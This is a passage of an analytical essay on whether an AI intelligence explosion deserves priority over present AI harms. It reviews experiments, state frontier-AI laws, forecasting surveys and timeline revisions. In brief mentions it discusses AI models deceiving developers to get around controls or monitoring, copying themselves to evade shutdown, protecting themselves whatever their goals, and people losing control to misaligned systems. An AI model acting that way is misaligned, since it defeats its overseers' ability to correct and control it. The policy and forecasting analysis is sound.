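Premise 5 of the priority claim is that acting on an intelligence explosion now does more good than acting on other harms. Many critics go further and say that even talking about such dangers does damage, because it distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from problems such as cyber attacks, child abuse material and disinformation. These critics usually object to talk of human extinction in general. The evidence is also about such talk, so it bears on the intelligence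 explosion only indirectly.

### What might be scarce

Attention to one risk can take attention from another only if both draw on the same limited resource, such as public concern, research money, legislators' time or pressure on companies. A survey can test whether this happens with public concern, but not with the others.

In their *Scientific American* article "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype", Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender write that research reports from corporate AI laboratories "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They also call the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023 toothless.

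*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) warns that if "AI safety" came to mean only preventing catastrophes from future systems, research on present harms would automatically get a lower priority, and governments would leave experts on those harms out of their deliberations. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) claims that the public comes to accept present harms as an unavoidable part of averting an apocalypse.

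### What headlines do to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The experiments had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3.

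Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as an existential threat to humanity. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential threat changed the average ratings.

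| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Both results in the first row remain statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, as does the +0.18 in Study 1. The +0.18 means that people who had read about extinction thought AI *more* capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of what distraction would produce.

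The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only result that supports the charge, and it narrowly misses significance after the correction. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with more people, the rating rose slightly. Judging from the reported figures, Study 3 makes a true drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. The title of their article is therefore slightly too strong, but any distraction from headlines like these is probably small.

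People in every group of Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the *impact* of the two kinds of risk about equally, which is odd if they took extinction literally. The ratings may partly reflect a general unease about AI.

These experiments measured the effect of reading five headlines once, and years of coverage could have a larger effect. A person can also rate both risks nine out of ten, but a legislature that spends an afternoon on one bill cannot spend it on another. The participants were members of the public, who do not set research budgets or committee agendas. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms. The ratings also don't measure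 whether people have become resigned to present harms, since someone can worry about a harm and still think it unavoidable.

Outside the experiments, people read about other AI risks as well as doomsday. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news coverage of AI risks tends to favour tangible harms to society, such as misuse, misinformation and economic damage.

### What researchers work on

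Whether research on catastrophes takes money from research on present harms depends on which budget funds it. Hastings-Woodhouse put safety's share of AI research at 1 to 3 per cent. If that share doubled from 2 to 4 per cent, and the money came evenly from all other AI research, that other research would shrink by only about 2 per cent. But if the money came from a foundation with a fixed budget for AI's effects on society, each extra dollar for one kind of risk would mean a dollar less for the other.

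Some evidence suggests that funders did not abandon work on AI's present harms. In November 2023, five months after hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for such work. They might have given more if nobody had mentioned extinction, and no one has data that could rule this out.

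*Brainrot* (2026) examines why researchers and companies neglect some present harms, in particular addiction to AI and the loss of skills through relying on it. It suggests that companies prioritize risks that the law already covers, such as hate speech, and risks that affect their profits. Harms to mental health are also harder to identify. If this is right, a present harm can be neglected because attention goes to other present harms, even if none goes to the risk of extinction. But these are proposed explanations, and *Brainrot* calls for further work to test them.

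### What legislators discuss

For legislators there is better evidence, at least in the United States. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed reports from all 18 state AI committees that had published one. They compared the risks in these reports with those in a sample of academic papers:

| Risk | Share of papers | Share of state reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
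| AI that works worse for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 41% | 16% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human interests | 48% | 0% |

None of the reports discussed AI with goals of its own, and few discussed environmental harm or concentrated power. Because the reports never mentioned rogue AI, discussion of it can't have displaced those other subjects in them.

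Talk of AI's benefits more plausibly draws attention away from its risks. Migineishvili and colleagues found that the reports covered benefits in more depth than risks across sectors and discussed no risks in agriculture. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups.

Reports are an imperfect guide to legislation, though. California and Illinois both had committees in the sample, and both states have passed laws that cover AI escaping its developer's control. States had enacted more than 131 other AI-related laws by 2024, before any of them had a comprehensive law on the most advanced models. The Trump administration proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules that would have blocked both kinds of law, but Congress rejected it.

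International summits offer a rough test of what happens when attention to existential risk falls. Brookings notes that policymakers focused on AI safety at the 2023 and 2024 conferences but moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit. If existential risk had been crowding out present harms, this shift should have freed time to discuss them. But that time could equally have gone to promoting AI, as much of the space in the state reports did.

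### Whether companies benefit

Hanna and Bender's claim about companies is partly about motive, because a company that warns of extinction also advertises its product's power. But a company can also benefit from the opposite message. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned that speculative predictions could crowd out more immediate challenges. A developer that expects strict safety rules has an obvious reason to say this. Motives on either side are therefore weak evidence about which risks are real.

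A more useful question is whether concern about catastrophes has increased or reduced companies' duties. *What Is AI Safety?* warns of "safety-washing", in which developers talk about preventing future catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. In 2023, concern about catastrophes led mainly to voluntary promises, but three states have since turned similar promises into legal duties.

### Three state laws

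California enacted the first of these laws, SB 53, which AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The New York State Senate (2026) published the final version as a bill in January, and it became law in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted the third, SB 315, in July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first to require independent audits.

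All three apply to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
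| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Regular summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the law itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

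A safety framework is a document in which a company explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from using a model internally before release. Covering internal use matters because an intelligence explosion would begin inside a company. Incident reports, frameworks, audits and whistleblower protection are also standard tools against present harms. The Illinois bill had broad support from both parties, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and a legislator could vote for it without believing that an explosion was coming.

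But these laws do little about most present harms. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by AI without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A hiring program that unfairly rejects 10,000 people does not qualify, and neither do the small harms that Kasirzadeh expects to add up over many years. The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois protect only employees whose job involves the risk of critical incidents, so they would not help a contractor who labels violent text.

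Even serious warnings can fall outside the definitions. If an incident like the Hugging Face break-in kills or injures nobody and causes less than a billion dollars of damage, a developer has to report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around controls or monitoring, and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. That exemption probably doesn't cover a test of hacking skill, but a company could still argue that the risk hadn't materially increased.

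The enforcement is fairly weak too. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. Companies write their own frameworks, and can comply with an undemanding one. Illinois auditors will check whether a company meets the law's framework requirements, not whether its models are safe. But the version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed gives auditors access to the unredacted documents, which would address part of the problem outsiders had with METR's assessment of Anthropic.

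Coverage under California's SB 53 also depends on what companies disclose about their training. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only large developer publicly known to meet the law's definition, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026).

These laws give some support to the worry that "safety" will come to mean only preventing catastrophe. They do not support the claim that companies escape other duties as a result, because the California and New York laws explicitly add their requirements to existing ones. Legislators could also extend the same tools to other harms, for example by requiring reports when a widely used system makes discriminatory errors.

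People who fear an intelligence explosion have their own reason to want more reporting. Chan and colleagues want to know how much of companies' research AI does, but none of the three laws specifically requires companies to report it. New York's new AI office could probably add this requirement without a new law, since it has the power to consider further reporting requirements.

### Policies that force a choice

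People can support better incident reports without deciding whether premise 5 is true. The premise matters for policies that would help against an intelligence explosion but would be very burdensome if one never came.

A limit on how fast AI capabilities may grow is the clearest example. Halving the pace of progress for four years would leave AI two years behind where it would otherwise have been. Much of the harm would fall on patients waiting for treatments that AI could help to find, and on workers and businesses that would have used better tools. AI companies and their investors would lose revenue. A limit would not fix biased systems already in use, though it would give regulators more time to deal with new ones. Critics who want less AI in schools and workplaces might therefore support a slowdown, while people who hold Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the governance view would see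 more to lose.

Limits on open models, whose weights anyone can download, would burden different people. University researchers use such models to study how AI works, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to an outside company. Small businesses and countries without leading AI companies would become more dependent on a few foreign suppliers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* raises the question of whose livelihoods are at stake when wealthy countries treat existential risk as the most important kind. The companies that sell closed models would gain, so the limits could worsen the concentration of power that many critics object to. The main argument for the limits is that a government can lift a restriction later but can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. They could also prevent some misuse even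 if no intelligence explosion happens.

Antitrust exemptions for joint slowdowns are the most awkward case because the companies that receive them could gain while others lose. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because they could use such agreements to keep prices high. AI companies may therefore hesitate to slow down together even if each would prefer to. If a government exempts them and no intelligence explosion comes, customers pay more for worse products and new companies find it harder to compete, while the companies that made the agreement save money on chips and research. A narrower exemption would reduce this harm. It could cover only specified dangerous work, require a regulator to supervise the agreement, and expire unless the government renewed it.

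### Limiting access instead of intelligence

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, thinks governments should prioritize limiting what AI systems know and can do over limiting how intelligent they are. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that a system's effect on the world depends on all three. However intelligent a system is, it needs access to a power grid to shut it down, and a mediocre system with the right passwords can do it.

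Luuk supports this with a simulation in which AI agents make progress by testing ideas. A more intelligent agent is better at choosing which idea to test, but each test takes the same time whichever agent runs it. An agent picks the best idea available with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas are useful, the chance of choosing a useful one is β + (1 − β)r.

If half the ideas are useful, an agent with β at 0.9 has a 95 per cent chance of choosing a useful one, and an agent with β at 0.1 has a 55 per cent chance, so the first is only 1.7 times as fast. If one idea in a hundred is useful, the first is about eight times as fast. Its advantage can never exceed nine times, the ratio of the two values of β. Slow tests also limit even an agent that always chooses a useful idea. In the simulation, such an agent took 902 units of time to finish with physical experiments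 and 9.4 with digital tests.

Luuk then made some steps require authorisation. In the digital version, this cut the more intelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because waiting for permission took up a larger share of its time. Luuk's advice includes giving AI systems only the access they need, requiring several people or a physical key to approve critical actions, and keeping dangerous knowledge out of training data.

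The simulation provides little evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will happen, because its limit on the advantage of intelligence follows directly from how the model defines intelligence, and its agents do not make themselves more intelligent. A cleverer researcher might design a test that settles ten questions at once. AI research is mostly digital, and Luuk accepts that progress can be fast where tests are fast and nothing blocks access. The argument is stronger about what happens after an intelligence explosion, because a highly intelligent system would still need access to laboratories, factories or weapons to do most kinds of physical damage.

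Most of the proposed controls would be worth having even without an intelligence explosion, since they also protect against criminals, careless employees and faulty software. Approvals do slow down useful work, and a model trained without dangerous biology may be less helpful to people developing vaccines. But the burden falls largely on organisations that give AI access to sensitive systems, so it is much narrower than the burden of slowing all AI progress.

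Luuk argues that limits on intelligence face a dilemma. If AI improves very quickly, nobody can reduce a running system's intelligence in time, and if it improves slowly, controls on access will work as well. The first half of the dilemma does not apply to a limit on training, which takes effect before the system exists. Luuk also objects that a developer that limits its own system leaves another free to start the explosion, and this is harder to answer. Controls inside AI companies have the same weakness, because they don't restrain a company that refuses to adopt them. Controls at a bank or power station, by contrast, can protect it from AI systems built by any developer.

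## What researchers and forecasters believe, and why they disagree

In 2008 and 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened a panel of senior researchers to discuss the long-term future of their field. The panel, whose report Thorstad quotes, was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control over intelligent machines. Some members still wanted more research, partly to settle what "intelligence explosion" meant. The panel met before anyone had built anything like today's systems, and it did not poll the field.

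By late 2023 researchers were much more divided. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. They asked about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Slightly more than half of those who answered gave the argument at least an even chance of being broadly correct, but fewer than a third thought it likely.

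The question was conditional, so the answers don't show that half of AI researchers expect an intelligence explosion. Someone who thinks the loop would work, but that AI won't take over research before 2100, could answer "likely". The question also covered technology in general, so someone who expects AI software to advance quickly while drug trials take as long as ever could answer "unlikely" and still accept premise 1 of the priority claim, that AI which improves AI would compress years of progress into months.

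Answers in the same survey depended heavily on wording. One version of a question asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. Another version asked about every *occupation*, and the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap is larger than the differences between most of the forecasters in this debate. Opinion can also change quickly, as the answer to the first version had been 2060 a year earlier.

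### Twenty-five interviews

Field and colleagues interviewed researchers about their views for 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI published most of their figures on automated research.

Field and colleagues found their 25 participants in three ways. Seven had written papers that turned up in searches for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". Eight came from conference workshops on subjects such as AI that writes code and models that improve themselves. The other ten came through professional contacts and earlier participants, who had been asked to recommend people who might disagree with them. Seven of the 25 worked at the leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked for nonprofits.

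Field and colleagues report that twenty participants called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and that many called it the main driver of AI risk. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify every other risk. One company researcher called it "a superset worry". In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only six raised the concentration of power.

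Only two of the 25 participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, most often about computing power. Twenty participants thought the risk was among the worst, so at least 11 of them also had such doubts. These views are compatible because an unlikely risk can still be urgent.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through a series of small improvements. Academics' views varied more, and several thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. A doctoral student argued that language models could not produce ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will do so. But a professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, which he pictured as an enormous search through possible ways to design and train a model.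 Fifteen participants, including optimists and sceptics, distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI would generate ideas easily but have difficulty telling good ones from bad.

The 25 participants are not a representative sample, and Field and colleagues don't claim they are. The researchers invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. If exactly half of those invited considered automated research one of the worst AI risks, and that half was four times as likely to accept, the result would still be 20 worried participants and five others. Searching for papers about intelligence explosions also finds people who think the subject deserves a paper, though some wrote theirs to criticise the idea.

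The counts are approximate. One author alone chose the categories, and an AI system sorted participants into some of them. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly keep their best research systems for internal use, but in the results, ten of the 20 with a clear view expected this, and another six gave more qualified answers.

Participants also said that their colleagues tended to think as they did, which makes each additional opinion less informative. If the views of seven researchers have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, averaging them gives about as much information as averaging two independent views. The arguments in the interviews are therefore more useful than the number of participants who held each view.

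### Forecasters and their record

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk for 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. After they had exchanged arguments for months, the median AI expert still saw a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster saw a chance of about 0.4 per cent.

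The Institute then ran a smaller adversarial collaboration, in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics worked together to find the source of their disagreement. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The most useful short-term question they found was whether evaluators would discover AI systems able to copy themselves and evade shutdown, but answering it was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. When the Institute asked about very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the worried group's median was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30 per cent. Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed, since the sceptics also thought AI could go badly wrong but expected it to take far longer.

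Both experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters' median forecast for when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030, but it happened in 2025. The experts came closer, but this is weak evidence for their estimate of extinction risk, because someone can predict test scores well and still be wrong about what powerful AI would do.

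The Institute now runs a standing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), that surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month, along with members of the public. The panel began with 339 experts, and the Institute plans to follow it for three years. Following the same people avoids a common problem that *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* points out, which is that an average can change simply because different people answered.

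The panel's first results, in November 2025, suggested that experts expect a large change but not necessarily an explosion. The median expert thought that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity or the car, and gave a 32 per cent chance that it would matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* summarises the survey wave that ended that December. In that wave, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026. AI again did better than most of the panel had expected.

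The Forecasting Research Institute corrected one of its early findings after a detailed critique by an outside reader. The Institute had reported that experts gave a 23 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks. But the question had asked them to predict what share of the panel would eventually choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert who was sure that 2030 would be ambiguous, and that 23 per cent of the panel would call it rapid, would give the same answer as one who saw a 23 per cent chance of unmistakably rapid change. The correction appears in the comments on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

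Even people who follow AI closely have found its pace hard to predict. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of the year the best AI system would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The record was then about five hours, and within weeks a new model had reached about 12. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative, though METR's estimate for the new model was uncertain, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 66 hours.

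### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The best-known forecast of an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI goes from fully automating computer programming to superintelligence during 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year, but his median was 2028 and his co-authors' medians were later. Many people took the title as a prediction, but the post suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case, in which AI progresses faster than in four out of five plausible futures.

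In January 2026, after newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had moved back his predicted date for the end of humanity, AI Futures Project published a history of its forecasts, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The table uses that history to show the years by which Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland saw a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The early dates are partly reconstructions.

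| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The two forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and about four years apart in January 2026. Most of that change came from Lifland, who says he once assumed people in AI safety were biased towards early dates, and then saw AI improve much faster than he had forecast.

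Both moved their dates later during 2025. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75. They also began to move their dates earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is AI so good that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. By August, his median was November 2027.

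The August forecast partly relied on a simple calculation, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) set out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*:

1. Estimate how much AI currently speeds up programming. Kokotajlo's median was a factor of two, which is a gain of 1 over working without AI.
2. Estimate how fast the gain is growing. He thought it doubled every five months.
3. Choose the speed-up at which AI could replace the programmers. He chose 20, a gain of 19.
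4. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

The first input is the hardest to measure. If AI had made programmers four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the same steps would give a date of September 2027. If it had made them only 4 per cent faster, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound, the date would be spring 2030. The three forecasters also differed greatly in how uncertain they were. Kokotajlo saw a 90 per cent chance of an automated coder by April 2030, while Lifland did not reach 90 per cent until October 2070.

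Kokotajlo was struck that two other methods, one based on the length of tasks AI can complete and one on AI companies' revenue, gave him almost the same answer. But he chose the inputs for all three methods, which makes the agreement less impressive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

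METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the forecasts of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they infer from it that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (Attributing 80 per cent of a doubling to AI gives roughly this figure, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74.) In August, even their most aggressive model had implied a less than 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

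Lifland and colleagues were right to change a model that had failed a test so badly, but it is less clear that they should have changed it this much. Their six calculations give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but nearly all of them depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures about itself. If METR's estimate is too high, most of the six will be wrong. If they had started from METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 instead, the part due to AI would be only about 1.3. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so an uneventful 2027 would not prove them wrong if a government had done so.

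### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Later that month Kokotajlo discussed these forecasts with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. He expected progress to accelerate a lot after that. Unless the companies slowed down substantially, he expected people to lose control to AI systems with the wrong aims within a couple of years.

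Erdil said he and Kokotajlo differed mainly on whether better AI can keep improving itself with a fixed stock of chips and roughly the same real-world data. He thought the evidence was too weak to put the chance of such an intelligence explosion above 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

Patel had expected a debate but found that Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on more than he thought. Both considered even the lower probability high enough that society needs a serious plan. The worked case in the section on weighing uncertain harms supports them. With its other numbers unchanged, the safety programme would save 800,000 expected lives if the chance of an explosion were 10 per cent, and 4 million if it were 50. The rival programme would save 100,000, so both men would choose the safety programme.

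They would still disagree on policy, because Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. They also disagreed about how AI systems would treat people once the systems greatly outnumbered and outthought them, and about how reassuring it is that today's systems mostly seem nice. In the worked case, the chance that an explosion kills everyone affects the result exactly as much as the chance that one happens, and informed people's estimates of how likely it is to kill everyone vary at least as widely.

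Erdil has also moved from the view he gave in an earlier interview with Patel, that AGI would take another three decades. Paul Christiano once argued that a gradual takeoff would give years of unmistakable warning. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano now sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Three well-informed people have therefore moved in the same direction, but their agreement counts for less because they have been looking at much the same evidence.

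### Facts, forecasts and values

Koçak and colleagues tested whether people who fear an intelligence explosion and people who dismiss it disagree simply because they value different things. They studied interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and critics. They used several language models to break each opinion about AI into its premises, and sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values.

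Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, considers the danger overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AI systems, much as a filter blocks spam. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy argues that controlling superintelligence permanently would be like writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

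Koçak and colleagues found the same pattern across the debate about existential risk, where most disagreements were about forecasts and causes. Values and definitions mattered much more in arguments about AI companions, where people disagree, for example, about whether relief from loneliness counts as a benefit when it comes from a machine. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk reached incompatible conclusions in 82 per cent of the pairs compared, against 37 per cent for jobs. Both sides can be right about jobs, because an optimist may be talking about average incomes and a pessimist about the people who get laid off.

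This is encouraging, because evidence can in principle settle a dispute about forecasts. But speakers left more than 40 per cent of their value judgements unstated, and the language models had to infer them. The interviews were also mostly about how dangerous AI is, and values probably matter more when people weigh that danger against present harms.

People who expect the same events can also disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to expect faster gains on benchmarks. But someone could expect rapid gains and still think human-level AI is far off, because benchmarks leave out much of what makes work difficult. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil. A higher test score would not have changed Erdil's mind much, because he doubted that such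 scores measure how close AI is to replacing people.

A simpler explanation is that some experts haven't looked into the subject. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two groups. One saw AI as a controllable tool, the other as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78 per cent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the name for Krakovna's point that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves whatever their goals. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

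This may mean that people worry more once they understand the arguments, or equally that people who are already worried read more about AI safety. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that the worry is justified. One way to separate the two explanations would be to teach the concepts to randomly chosen experts and see whether their views changed. Field's result does show that many unconcerned experts have not considered and rejected the main argument for concern, so their lack of concern is weak evidence against that argument.

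### What each side stands to gain

The people Field and colleagues interviewed offered explanations for the split between companies and universities. They said company researchers talk about self-improving AI at work, and their managers encourage it. Company researchers have also watched from the inside as systems improved, and one recalled that earlier arguments for a slowdown "just turned out to be false". Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where people remember decades of broken promises about AI. A doctoral student said raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

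People at AI companies and academics each have reasons to lean the way they do. AI companies need investors, who pay more for a company that might soon automate research, and their employees often own shares. People who already expect rapid progress are also more likely to work at these companies. Academics who make wild predictions risk their reputations, and perhaps their funding, while those who are too cautious rarely face consequences. We can't correct for these pressures by averaging the two groups' forecasts, because nobody knows how strong the pressures are on either group.

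Researchers' views may also depend on where they work. A professor in China told Field and colleagues that people there mostly thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies cared more about useful products. Participants with experience of Germany and Britain reported similar scepticism. These are a few people's impressions, but they suggest that a survey centred on San Francisco would overstate how widely AI researchers share the concerns common there.

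### Views that can absorb almost any evidence

A workshop in July 2025 suggested that new data would not easily reduce the disagreement, even if it is mostly about forecasts. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but disagreed widely about how likely it was and how it ranked among other AI risks.

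Participants often talked past one another because they had different pictures of how automation works. Toner and colleagues describe four possibilities. Progress could keep accelerating, fizzle out, or be limited by the speed of the tasks that AI can't do. Or the range of research work could keep expanding, so that whenever AI takes over a task, progress turns out to need a new kind of work that only people can do.

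All four could look much the same for years, since in each of them AI writes more of the code and research gets faster for a while. Suppose a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress sees a basic lack of intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress blames the software connecting the model to the computer and predicts that performance will jump once it is fixed. If AI then takes over another large share of research tasks, the person who expects fast progress sees evidence of an accelerating feedback loop. The other replies that these tasks were the easiest to specify and check, so AI is only getting to the hard ones sooner.

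Either reply could be true, but a person who always has such a reply available will never have to change their mind. Toner and colleagues conclude that an explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

Participants also disagree about whether AI good enough to do AI research would be good at most other things, as do Patel and Cunningham and colleagues. If it needed large amounts of new data for each field, AI companies could automate their own research well before the effects reached anyone else, and governments might have some time to respond.

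Over the past year, evidence has changed forecasts more than the workshop expected. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later when progress fell behind their scenario, and earlier when METR reported an acceleration. Erdil's dates also moved. People can evidently learn from data even when they have an explanation ready for it, though these three may be unusual, since they publish their forecasts and are publicly criticized when they are wrong.

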